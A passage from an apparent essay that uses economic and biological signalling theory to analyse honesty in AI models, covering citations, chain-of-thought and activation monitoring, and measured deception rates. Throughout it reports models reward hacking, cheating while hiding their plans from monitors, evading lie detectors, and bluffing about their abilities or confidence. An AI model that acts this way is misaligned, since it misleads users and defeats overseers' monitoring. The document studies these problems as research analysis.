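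In this setting, the answer "I don't know" corresponds to silence. Suppose a coding model can choose whether to run tests, and the evaluator scores its work by how good the code seems. If the model runs the tests and they fail, it could claim that it had no chance to run them. If the evaluator scores untested code as average, this false excuse scores higher than the truth. As in the table for uninformed sellers, training would then favour reporting success when the tests pass and claiming ignorance when they fail badly.

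If developers record which commands an AI model runs, the evaluator knows whether it has seen the results and can score a missing report as a failure. In Milgrom's model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A log lets the evaluator check part of such a statement, but not the part about what the AI learned in training. If an AI recommends a medicine and writes that it knows of no interactions with the patient's other drugs, the log doesn't show whether it knows of any.

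Giving every "I don't know" the lowest score encourages disclosure when answers are verifiable, but it encourages guessing when they aren't. A model with no information about which of four options is right gets a quarter of a point on average by picking one, so it will guess if "I don't know" earns nothing.

### Training for citations

A citation counts as verifiable disclosure only if someone checks it. Until then it is cheap talk, since a model can write an invented reference as easily as a real one. Software can catch most invented references by searching for the title. It is harder to detect when a real paper does not support the sentence that cites it, because the evaluator has to read the paper and understand the claim.

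Wu, Zou and colleagues at Stanford measured the second problem in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). When GPT-4o answered medical questions with access to web search, the sources it cited did not support about 30 per cent of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Web search deals with invented references by giving the model real pages to cite, but it evidently did not ensure that those pages supported the text. Developers who penalise only dead references could make this worse, because an irrelevant real paper would then score better than an invented one.

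*SelfCite* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions about a long document and cite the sentences that support each statement. It removes the cited sentences and measures how much less likely the model is to write the same statement, then keeps only the cited sentences and measures whether the statement remains likely. A citation does well on both tests if the statement depends on it and needs little else. Using these tests as a reward to train the model and select answers improved the standard measure of citation quality by up to 5.3 points out of 100.

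The reward needs no human rater, so it is easy to apply to every answer. But it measures whether the cited passage leads the model to its statement. A model that misreads a passage can pass both tests, because it will misread the passage the same way each time. The tests also ignore the sentences that the model did not cite.

Milgrom's salesman model would predict selective citation, and *Verification Required* reports a similar kind of selective omission. A user who reads three of thirty relevant references is like Milgrom's buyer, who can absorb only k pieces of data, and will be misled unless they are sceptical about the other twenty-seven. Evaluators could reduce this problem by searching for contrary sources. That takes more work than checking the references supplied, but they could do it for a random sample of answers and penalise serious omissions heavily.

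### The chain of thought as an index

Disclosures fail when a sender withholds them, but a sender cannot withhold an index. The most promising candidate for an index in language models is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a task with many dependent steps it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The text is then part of the calculation, much as the vocal tract is part of what produces a roar, and a monitor that reads it can see what the answer depended on.

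This holds only when the model needs to write out its reasoning to find the answer. A model that can find the answer without writing anything down can write any reasoning at all, so its chain of thought is closer to cheap talk. Anthropic researchers found evidence of this in 2025, when they put hints about the answers into test questions. Models often changed their answers to match the hint but usually did not mention it in their reasoning. Using a hint takes little computation, so the result is only weak evidence against monitoring the chain of thought on difficult tasks.

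OpenAI researchers reported the same year that a monitor with access to a model's chain of thought caught much more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only its actions and final output. They later compared many models and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scales they examined had not made monitoring much harder. Developers had mostly left these models' reasoning out of the reward.

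Putting the chain of thought into the reward can break the tie. Suppose a model attempts a task honestly 90 per cent of the time, cheats and writes down its plan 9 per cent, and cheats with innocuous reasoning 1 per cent. An honest attempt earns a reward of 1 and cheating earns 2. A developer adds a monitor that subtracts 2 from the reward for any answer whose reasoning mentions cheating. With the KL penalty's weight β at 0.25, multiplying each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, gives these results.

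| Behaviour | Before training | Trained without the monitor's penalty | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 90% | 14% | 62% |
| Cheating, plan written down | 9% | 77% | 0.1% |
| Cheating, plan not written down | 1% | 9% | 38% |

The penalty more than halves the cheating in this example but hides nearly all of what remains. With β at 0.1, hidden cheating would make up more than 99 per cent of outputs. Both versions would look almost perfectly honest to a developer who judged them by the monitor.

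OpenAI's researchers found the same pattern when they penalised a model for reasoning that their monitor flagged. Under strong pressure, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote down its intentions. The researchers recommended against applying such pressure to the reasoning of advanced models. When OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had not directly supervised their chains of thought, and warned that the reasoning could therefore contain inaccurate or objectionable material. Developers who follow this practice have to hide or summarise the raw reasoning if they want to show users something more polished.

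Training can still change a model's reasoning when graders see only its answers. The same weights produce both, so training that removes certain phrases from answers may also remove them from the reasoning. Innocuous reasoning may also lead to answers that convince the grader more easily, because the model tends to continue in the same tone. Small experiments in 2025 found both effects. A developer can weaken the first by using separate weights for the reasoning and the answer, but must then train a more complicated system.

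### Activations as an index

A model's activations look like an even better candidate, since the model can't produce an answer without them. But a lie detector also needs the activations to be tied to lying. It learns that link as a correlation from examples, and training can break it, as happened in the lie-detector experiments. A model's knowledge may be easier to read than its lying. Bottman and Oblomkov's classifier still found the right answers in a model that had collapsed into bluffing, so training had apparently changed what the model reported more than what it represented.

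One way to preserve either index is to use it only for auditing, and never for reward. Some selection still occurs, because developers act on what audits find. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, 40 per cent produce a model whose cheating the monitor detects, and 10 per cent produce one whose cheating it misses. A developer who discards every flagged run and tries again will end up with a model whose cheating is undetected one time in six instead of one in ten. Retraining until no cheating is detected is therefore a form of training against the monitor, though a far weaker one than applying a penalty to every answer.

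## Fourth view: competition for approval keeps informed senders honest

The proofs, tests and written reasoning in the last section all come from the sender whose claims are in doubt. A receiver with two senders can get further evidence by comparing their claims. According to the fourth view, a sender who knows the truth will then tell it, because a false claim could lose the receiver's approval to a rival. But senders can also win approval by agreeing with the receiver, and economists were the first to work out the theory of this problem.

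### Experts who lean towards the expected answer

In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled an expert who wants only to look well informed. The expert gets some private information about the state and sends a costless message. The evaluator later learns the true state, compares it with the message and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. Unlike the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model, this expert earns no commission and doesn't care what the evaluator does with the advice.

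Suppose a stock analyst's private information is right 70 per cent of the time, and the client already thinks the price has an 80 per cent chance of rising. If the analyst's information points to a fall, the chance of a rise is still 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 per cent. The analyst therefore looks better on average by forecasting a rise whatever the information, so the client learns nothing from the forecast. The client's estimate stays at 80 per cent, whereas an honest forecast would have moved it to either 63 or 90 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy, honesty is stable only if the client's initial estimate is between 30 and 70 per cent.

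The analyst in this example can report only two things. When private information can take any value on a scale, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that complete honesty is impossible except in special cases, such as when the evaluator has no prior expectation. In their main examples, the expert shades the report towards what the evaluator expects, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), found that the expert can credibly send at most two messages, which can show which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

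*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports the basic mechanism. Reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth, though some results did not fit the theory.

Adding more experts does not by itself make them more honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when several experts have independent information and care how they compare with one another, each behaves as if the others were absent.

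### An expert against a rival who knows nothing

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who must choose one of two speakers, each of whom wants only to be chosen. In the older model, the expert's payoff is the evaluator's opinion.

The state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows it exactly, while the rival knows nothing about it. The speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge considers both equally likely. Both speakers send a number at the same time. The judge also has a private signal, which differs from the true state by a random error of at most e. She wants to pick the expert.

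Suppose e is 0.2 and the judge's signal is 0.4. She then knows that the truth lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so she can reject any message outside that range. Background knowledge of this kind lets someone spot an impossible claim without knowing the right answer.

The model has many equilibria, including babbling. In the equilibrium best for the judge, the expert reports the true state and the rival draws a number at random from the same distribution as the true state. If only one message fits the judge's signal, she chooses that speaker and is always right. If both fit, she considers them equally likely to be true and favours the speaker whose number is further from zero.

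A fabricated number passes the judge's check with probability e for most values, and less often near the ends of the scale. The average is e − e²/3, or 18.7 per cent when e is 0.2. Since the judge is wrong half the time when both messages fit, she picks the rival in 9.3 per cent of contests. When e is 1, the largest error the model allows, she picks the rival a third of the time.

### Why close calls go to the more extreme answer

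The judge cannot simply toss a coin when both messages fit her signal. If she did, the rival would give only moderate numbers, because they are more likely to fit than extreme ones. The judge could then infer that extreme answers came from the expert, and she would choose them whenever they fitted. The rival would then do better by giving extreme answers again.

This cycle stops only when every answer is equally good for the rival. Extreme answers pass the check less often, so they have to win more often when they pass. The table gives the figures for e = 0.2.

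| Rival's message | Chance of fitting the judge's signal | Chance of winning if it fits | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 47% | 9.3% |
| 0.8 or −0.8 | 17.5% | 53% | 9.3% |
| 1 or −1 | 10% | 93% | 9.3% |

The expert's honesty follows from the rival's indifference between messages. Suppose the expert replaces the true value with another one. The switch can turn a loss into a win only when the judge's signal fits the rival's message at least as well as it fits the truth. It can turn a win into a loss only when the signal fits the truth at least as well as it fits the rival's message. Now suppose a rival makes the same switch against an honest expert. The opponent's message is then the true one, so signals that make the switch help are at least as common as they were for the expert, and signals that make it hurt are no more common. The expert therefore gains no more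 from switching than the rival does, and the rival gains nothing because it is indifferent.

For example, an expert who reports 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 fails the judge's check a quarter of the time. The only benefit is a better chance of winning the contests where both messages fit.

Since the expert never lies in this equilibrium, every fabrication comes from the rival. Overall, fabrications are spread across the scale exactly as true answers are, so the judge cannot recognise one by its position on the scale alone. That changes when she trusts one speaker more from the start. If she gives one speaker a 60 per cent chance of being the expert, that speaker bluffs only with numbers between −0.67 and 0.67, while the less trusted speaker still bluffs across the whole scale. A more trusted speaker should therefore fabricate less extreme answers, and an experimenter could test this by telling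 raters which of two systems is usually more reliable.

Hörner and Onuchic also prove that the judge cannot do better by committing to a different selection rule in advance or by holding a more elaborate debate. Letting one speaker hear the other first makes the judge worse off when e is below 0.25.

### From the contest to training

Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to training on human comparisons. The expert is a system with access to the source or tool that a question requires, the rival is a system without it, and the judge is a human rater who knows something about the subject. On this reading, even a rater who can only rule out some wrong answers is enough to keep the informed system honest.

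The most obvious worry is the rule for close calls. A rater who finds both answers plausible has no reason of her own to prefer the surprising one, let alone by exactly the margin the rule requires. When e is 0.2 and she tosses a coin instead, the rival sticks to moderate answers and wins 10 per cent of the time rather than 9.3. The expert still does best by telling the truth, because a true answer always passes the check. So the exact rule matters little, provided the rater does not favour the less surprising answer.

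If she always sides with the answer nearer the middle, the rival says 0 every time and wins 20 per cent of contests. Honesty is also no longer the best strategy for some experts. When the truth is 0.1, an honest expert beats that rival only a quarter of the time, but by also saying 0, the expert would give the judge two identical answers and win half the time. Researchers have found that raters tend to reward agreement, and a reward model would reproduce that tendency, so this is the more realistic danger.

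Another problem is that standard preference training uses the same policy to write both answers, so on most questions either both are informed or neither is. If neither is, the rater rewards the more plausible fabrication, and there is no informed competitor to keep the contest honest. Developers could get closer to the theoretical model by comparing an answer written with a search tool or a document against one written without it.

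The theory also needs one speaker to know everything the other knows. Hörner and Onuchic extend their result to an expert with imperfect information, as long as the rival sees only a degraded version of what the expert sees. Their proof no longer works if each speaker has independent information, as two rival language models trained on different data probably would.

### An agent that earns a fee for every task

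Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion about a single sender. An AI agent tells a user how confident it is that it can do a task, and the user either delegates the task for a fee or does it herself. The agent collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user learns how well it does the task only if she delegates. Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever maximises their fees. The user does not know which kind she has, or how often its tasks are easy for it.

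Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, the effort of doing it herself is equivalent to a loss of 4, and the agent's fee is 1. She gets 6 by doing the work herself. If the agent succeeds with probability p, she gets 10p − 1 on average by delegating, so delegating is better only if p is above 0.7. If the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones, she gets 8 on average by delegating an easy task but only 0.5 by delegating a hard one. A bluff about a hard task therefore leaves her 5.5 worse off on average than doing it herself, and earns the agent 1.

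Honest reporting cannot last even though the user punishes agents she distrusts. If she believed that every report was honest, she would attribute any failure to the 10 per cent of easy tasks that go wrong. A failed bluff would then not damage the agent's reputation, so the agent could earn a fee by bluffing and lose nothing. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either period of their two-period game, except where the reports do not affect the agent's payoff.

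Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure counts against the agent. Suppose the agent puts weight δ on today's fee and 1 − δ on tomorrow's, and a single failure would lose the user's trust. Bluffing on a hard task gains δ and loses 0.85(1 − δ) on average, so it is profitable when δ is above 0.46. A more patient agent, with δ below 0.46, bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It never stops completely, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again. An agent whose reputation can survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

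The more honest and able the user believes the agent to be, the more readily she excuses its failures and the more it can bluff. Reputation therefore mainly restrains the agents that users trust least.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it the true probability of success for each task, so that it could not simply be mistaken about its chances. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and low confidence on fewer than 2 per cent of the easy ones.

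The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When bluffing on every hard task was the only equilibrium, it bluffed 72 per cent of the time. The payoffs it stated explain much of the gap. It estimated a 68 per cent chance that the user would accept a confident report when she was certain to accept it, and it usually chose the report that was best by its own estimates. A model that predicted users more accurately would presumably bluff more.

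In another test the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82 per cent and got 73 per cent right. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19, and cut the difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones from 0.29 to 0.14. Among answers it rated at 90 per cent or higher, accuracy fell from 87 to 74 per cent.

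To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues combined the reports from the first experiment with their model of the user. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, because "high" no longer separated easy tasks from hard ones. These figures are calculated for an ideal user. As in the adviser experiments, the payoffs appeared only in a prompt, so training might produce more or less bluffing.

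### Why the two models disagree

Both models reward the sender for being used, so that cannot be the difference between them.

| | Hörner and Onuchic | Arghal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | An expert and a rival who knows nothing | One agent |
| What earns the reward | Winning the judge's choice | Each delegated task, whatever the result |
| When the receiver can catch a false claim | Before choosing | After delegating |
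| What honesty costs the sender | Nothing, for the expert | The fee, if the task is hard |

Timing is part of the answer. A false claim can make the expert lose the present contest, whereas a bluffing agent always collects the current fee and risks only future ones. But checking the agent's claims before delegating would not be enough to make it honest. Even if the user caught nine bluffs in ten, the agent would still bluff in the last period, when no future fee is at stake, because a bluff would have a one-in-ten chance of earning a fee and an honest admission would earn nothing.

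The last row of the table matters more. The expert in the contest has the best answer, so honesty helps it win. The agent with a hard task can be honest only by admitting that it will probably fail, and then the work goes elsewhere. Its counterpart in the contest is the rival, who also lacks what the receiver wants and also bluffs every time. In both models, then, senders who don't know the answer bluff. Competition protects the receiver only because somebody else in the contest has the right answer and will usually beat them, not because it makes them admit their ignorance.

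Adding a second agent to the Confidence Game would help the user for the same reason, but only on tasks that one of the two agents finds easy. When both find a task hard, both have reason to bluff.

One way to change this is to let the judge refuse both speakers. Hörner and Onuchic note that if she could abstain and commit to a rule in advance, she could identify the expert perfectly, because both speakers know which of them is the expert. For example, she could refuse both whenever both claimed to be the expert, so the rival would gain nothing by claiming it. Raters who compare answers rarely have that option.

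### Training models to win audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the outcomes of contests between messages. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them.

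El and Zou tried two ways of training models on these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Each method used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material for false claims.

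The table shows the results for text feedback. The lead is how far the trained model's share of wins against the original model exceeded 50 per cent.

| Task | Model | Lead, in points | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
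| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, but the product description did not mention the material. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models.

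The headline percentages make these changes look larger than they are. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. The 14 per cent rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The increase for Qwen's social media posts is much larger, at about 31 per thousand. On the same task, Llama won more contests while making fewer false claims.

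El and Zou also checked that the gains extended beyond simulated customers. Human participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, which is a measure of persuasiveness and not accuracy.

The experiments count against the simple version of the fourth view, that competing for approval is enough to keep an informed sender honest. These models had the facts, and competition made most of them less accurate. But the audience saw only the messages, so it could reject a false claim only if the claim conflicted with something it already knew, and nobody later found out that the watch case was not silicone. The contest lacked both the check that keeps the expert honest in Hörner and Onuchic's model and the delayed discovery that restrains the agent in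 Arghal and colleagues' game. Both theories predict false claims under those conditions, but neither explains why there were so few. The models' earlier training may have left them with a habit of accuracy that a single pass of fine-tuning did not remove.

A version of the sales task could test the fourth view more directly. The experimenter would vary how many facts the simulated customers know about each product. In each contest, a model with the product description would compete against one without it, and training would reward both for winning. If Hörner and Onuchic are right, the informed model's pitches should stay accurate even when customers know only a little, and the false claims should come from the model that had to guess.

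## Fifth view: a minority of signals stays deceptive

The models that El and Zou trained made few false claims, and the simulated customers had little chance of catching them. On the fifth view, such a low rate of deception can last indefinitely. Receivers have no reason to ignore a signal that is usually true, so senders can profit from false signals as long as they stay rare.

### Mimicry and the trust threshold

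Wasps are striped, and birds that try to eat them soon learn to avoid striped insects. Hoverflies have similar stripes but no sting, so birds avoid them too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in Amazonian butterflies in 1862.

A bird that avoids a striped insect gains g if the insect is a wasp, because it escapes a sting. It loses l if the insect is a hoverfly, because it misses a meal. If a fraction f of striped insects are hoverflies, avoiding them is worth

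(1 − f)g − fl

on average. This is positive as long as f is below g/(g + l), which is the bird's trust threshold.

For a starving bird, a missed meal might be nine times as bad as a sting (g = 1, l = 9). It will then avoid striped insects only while hoverflies make up less than 10 per cent of them. For a well-fed bird with the opposite stakes, the threshold is 90 per cent, so most of the striped insects it avoids could be harmless.

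The hoverfly's protection is frequency-dependent, meaning it depends on how common hoverflies are. While hoverflies are rare, birds leave them alone and they multiply. Above the threshold, birds start eating striped insects, which harms both hoverflies and wasps. If nothing else limits the hoverflies, their share should settle near the threshold.

### Drongos and their victims

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives alarm calls when it sees a predator, and pied babblers feeding nearby flee. The drongo also gives false alarms and takes the food that the babblers leave behind. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, babblers are safer from predators if they respond to drongos, but they have to tolerate some theft.

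Babblers could limit the theft by ignoring a call that has often been false. Tom Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that drongos get around this by varying their calls. A drongo can mimic the alarm calls of other species, and it tends to switch calls when the last one failed, so experience of one false call does little to protect babblers from the next. The policies that learned to evade Cundy and Gleave's lie detector similarly told lies of a kind it missed.

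Other animals defend themselves by sorting the calls they hear. Siberian jays give false warnings to get at their neighbours' food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays, which fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* reports that capuchin monkeys often ignore alarm calls given during contests over food. A listener that sorts calls by caller or context can apply the trust threshold to each kind of call separately, so it can ignore the suspicious ones and still run from the rest.

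### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Hoverflies cannot choose whether to have stripes, but where any sender can lie, a theory of rare deception also has to explain why some senders don't. The usual model is a game that John Maynard Smith named after Sir Philip Sidney, an Elizabethan soldier and poet. By tradition, the fatally wounded Sidney gave his water to another soldier whose need was greater. In a Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith explains that he made the other soldier Sidney's brother in the game to give Sidney a stake in his survival.

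Biologists usually describe the game as being between a parent and a chick. The chick knows whether it is needy or healthy, but the parent doesn't. The chick can beg, at a cost c, or stay silent. The parent then decides whether to give it food, which costs the parent d. The food is worth a to a needy chick and b to a healthy one. Each values the other's gains and losses at a fraction k of its own, where k is how closely they are related.

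Suppose k is 0.5, a is 1, b is 0.4, d is 0.3 and c is 0.05, and one chick in five is needy.

| | Needy chick | Healthy chick |
|---|---|---|
| What the parent gains by feeding it | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| What the chick gains by being fed | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 |

The parent wants to feed only needy chicks, but healthy chicks want food too. Begging would be fully honest only if a healthy chick lost more by begging than the 0.25 it gains from the food, and it loses only 0.05.

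If only needy chicks begged, parents would feed every chick that begged, so healthy chicks would start begging too. But if every chick begged, feeding one would be worth 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04 to the parent on average, so parents would stop feeding them. Chicks would then lose 0.05 by begging and gain nothing. Neither side can settle on a single course of action, but a mixture can be stable.

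In the mixture, parents must do equally well by feeding a begging chick or refusing it. They gain 0.2 from a true signal and lose 0.1 from a false one, so their trust threshold is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. If a share s of healthy chicks beg, the share of begging that is false is 0.8s/(0.2 + 0.8s), which equals two-thirds when s is 0.5. Healthy chicks must also do equally well by begging or staying silent. If parents feed begging chicks with probability q, a healthy chick gains 0.25q on average from begging and loses 0.05, so q must be 0.2. Needy chicks always beg, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 0.85 is worth 0.17, which is more than they lose by begging.

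In general, with costs that simply add up as they do here, the probability that a begging chick is needy and the probability that its parent feeds it are

x = (d − kb) / (k(a − b)) and q = c / (b − kd)

Game theorists call this outcome a hybrid equilibrium. In 2013 Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed it to explain how communication can be partly honest even though the signals cost little. Scientific American's *Hunger Game* quotes Zollman's summary that parents should sometimes feed a begging chick but never a silent one.

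Begging raises the probability that a chick is needy from 20 to 33 per cent, and silent chicks are always healthy, so the signals carry information. But two in three begging chicks are healthy, so false signals need not be a minority in a stable system. They are a minority only if the receiver loses more by responding to a false signal than it gains by responding to a true one.

The parent also gains nothing from the information, since it does equally well whether it feeds a begging chick or refuses it. Because it bears half the cost of its chick's begging, it would be slightly better off if chicks could not beg. Only needy chicks benefit, by 0.12 each. These signals narrowly fail the usual test of honesty, which is that receivers do better by heeding the signals than by ignoring them.

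### Why a higher price may not reduce lying

The cost of begging, c, does not affect how many healthy chicks beg in this equilibrium. If c doubles to 0.10, parents feed 40 per cent of begging chicks instead of 20, but half the healthy chicks still beg. False begging stops only when c passes 0.25.

The parent's stake does change the rate of lying. If the parent gives up 0.35 instead of 0.3 to feed a chick, it has a net gain of 0.15 from feeding a needy chick and a net loss of 0.15 from feeding a healthy one. Its threshold drops to one-half, and the share of healthy chicks that beg falls from 50 to 25 per cent. On the first view, a moderate penalty for lying should reduce exaggeration, as it does in Kartik's model, but in the fifth view's hybrid equilibrium it changes only how readily receivers respond.

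There is little evidence of hybrid equilibria in nature. Parent blue-footed boobies sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it, which would fit the theory. But the biologist Hugh Drummond told Scientific American that the parents might be waiting for the food to digest enough to bring up. Kane and Zollman warn that a hybrid equilibrium can look like an honest system with some noise, and suggest looking for variation in how senders signal and how receivers respond. In their model, mixed populations can also circle around the equilibrium without settling on it, so a single survey might find much more or less lying than the formulas predict.

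Rubin and colleagues observed partly informative signalling in a laboratory experiment on people. Számadó and colleagues point out, however, that the experiment's only comparison was with a group whose interests were aligned. The experiment therefore could not show whether the signals were partly honest because of what they cost or because of what cheats stood to lose.

### Honest on average

Deception can also persist because some senders lose less by lying than others. In 1993, Grafen himself and Rufus Johnstone argued that stable signals need to be honest only on average, and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

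Suppose that in Spence's job market half the workers are of each type, the threshold for education is 1.2, and one in ten of the less productive workers has wealthy parents and pays only 0.6 for education, the same as a productive worker. These workers will get educated and make up 9 per cent of educated workers. The employer breaks even by paying educated workers 1.91 instead of 2. The other less productive workers still find education too expensive, so the false signals do not spread.

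A mixed audience can have a similar effect. In *Why Animals Lie*, Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006) model listeners who still partly believe a signal although senders use it deceptively a substantial part of the time. Earlier models had one sender and one receiver, and this one adds another receiver, such as an eavesdropper who could use an honest signal for its own advantage (New York Times, 2006). A bird that always called honestly when it found food would inform its rivals as well as its mate. An occasional false call could mislead the rivals, and the mate would still do well to respond if most calls were true.

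### Why rare lies are hard to remove

People who use a language model face the same choice as the bird with the striped insects. Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and exposes any falsehood, and acting on a false answer wastes 100 minutes. Checking saves time on average only if more than 5 per cent of answers are false.

Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and relying on a false one loses 100. If a model gives false answers 10 per cent of the time, its users should check everything, and none of them will be misled. If a better model gives false answers 4 per cent of the time, its users should check nothing. They will be misled 4 times in 100, but they will lose an average of 4 minutes per answer instead of 5. The more reliable model deceives people more often because its answers are true often enough that checking them isn't worthwhile. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The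 corruption of honest signalling*, made the same argument about animals. When fully assessing a signaller takes a lot of time or effort and the extra information is worth little, receivers do better to settle for a signal that is easier to assess.

Rarity also makes lies harder for developers to find. If 2 per cent of outputs are deceptive, an evaluator who reads 500 outputs will find about ten lies. If those are of ten different kinds, the evaluator has one example of each, which is probably too few to train a good detector. But training may also reinforce rare lies less, and so spread them less, since Cundy and Gleave's reward model was worse at recognising them.

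### Rates measured in deployed models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, provides the most direct measurement. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. An automated monitor read the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8 per cent of responses from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and about 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

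On a separate test set, OpenAI estimated that 81 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive cases. If both figures held for the real conversations, the true rates would be about 4.6 and 2.0 per cent. But the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is, so the true rates would be lower if deception was more common in the test set than in the real conversations.

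For the same reason, monitoring gets less precise as models deceive less often. At a true deception rate of 2 per cent, the figures above imply that the monitor wrongly flags about 0.4 per cent of honest responses. If the true rate fell to 0.2 per cent and the monitor stayed the same, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

These percentages do not measure deception in the functional sense, because the monitor did not check whether the model gained anything from the false statements. OpenAI suggests that one cause is reward for tricking fallible graders. To counter this, the company trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Deception became less common in every category OpenAI measured except one, in which the model left out citations that its instructions required. In many of those cases it had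 no relevant source to cite.

OpenAI also tested both models in situations that had led earlier models to deceive.

| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle that cannot be overcome | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

For later models, OpenAI has tried to estimate such rates before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the method, in which the new model rewrites the responses in past conversations and researchers count how often an undesired behaviour appears. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested it on four models with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4,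 they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from real use.

When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. Its estimates were also closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 such categories, but in only 3 of 9 categories with smaller changes. The method is therefore good at detecting large shifts, but a developer could not rely on it to tell whether deception had fallen from 2.1 to 1.8 per cent. The replayed conversations also contain the earlier model's replies, so the new model has to continue a conversation it might have conducted differently.

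The list of deceptive behaviours to count has also grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* adds two that researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Nobody can measure the rate of a kind of deception they haven't thought of or come across, so the published figures are best read as rates of known kinds.

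OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though these flags cover more than deception. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when told to try. If the flags depended even partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. Distinguishing this from a real drop in misbehaviour would require a check that doesn't use the reasoning, such as comparing the model's claims with a log of its actions.

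### One sender in many situations

Hoverflies and the wasps they mimic are different animals, and begging chicks may each behave differently, so a theory of mimicry deals with numbers of individuals. All copies of a deployed model have the same weights, so a deception rate of 2 per cent means that the same policy misleads in only some situations, rather than that two copies in a hundred are liars.

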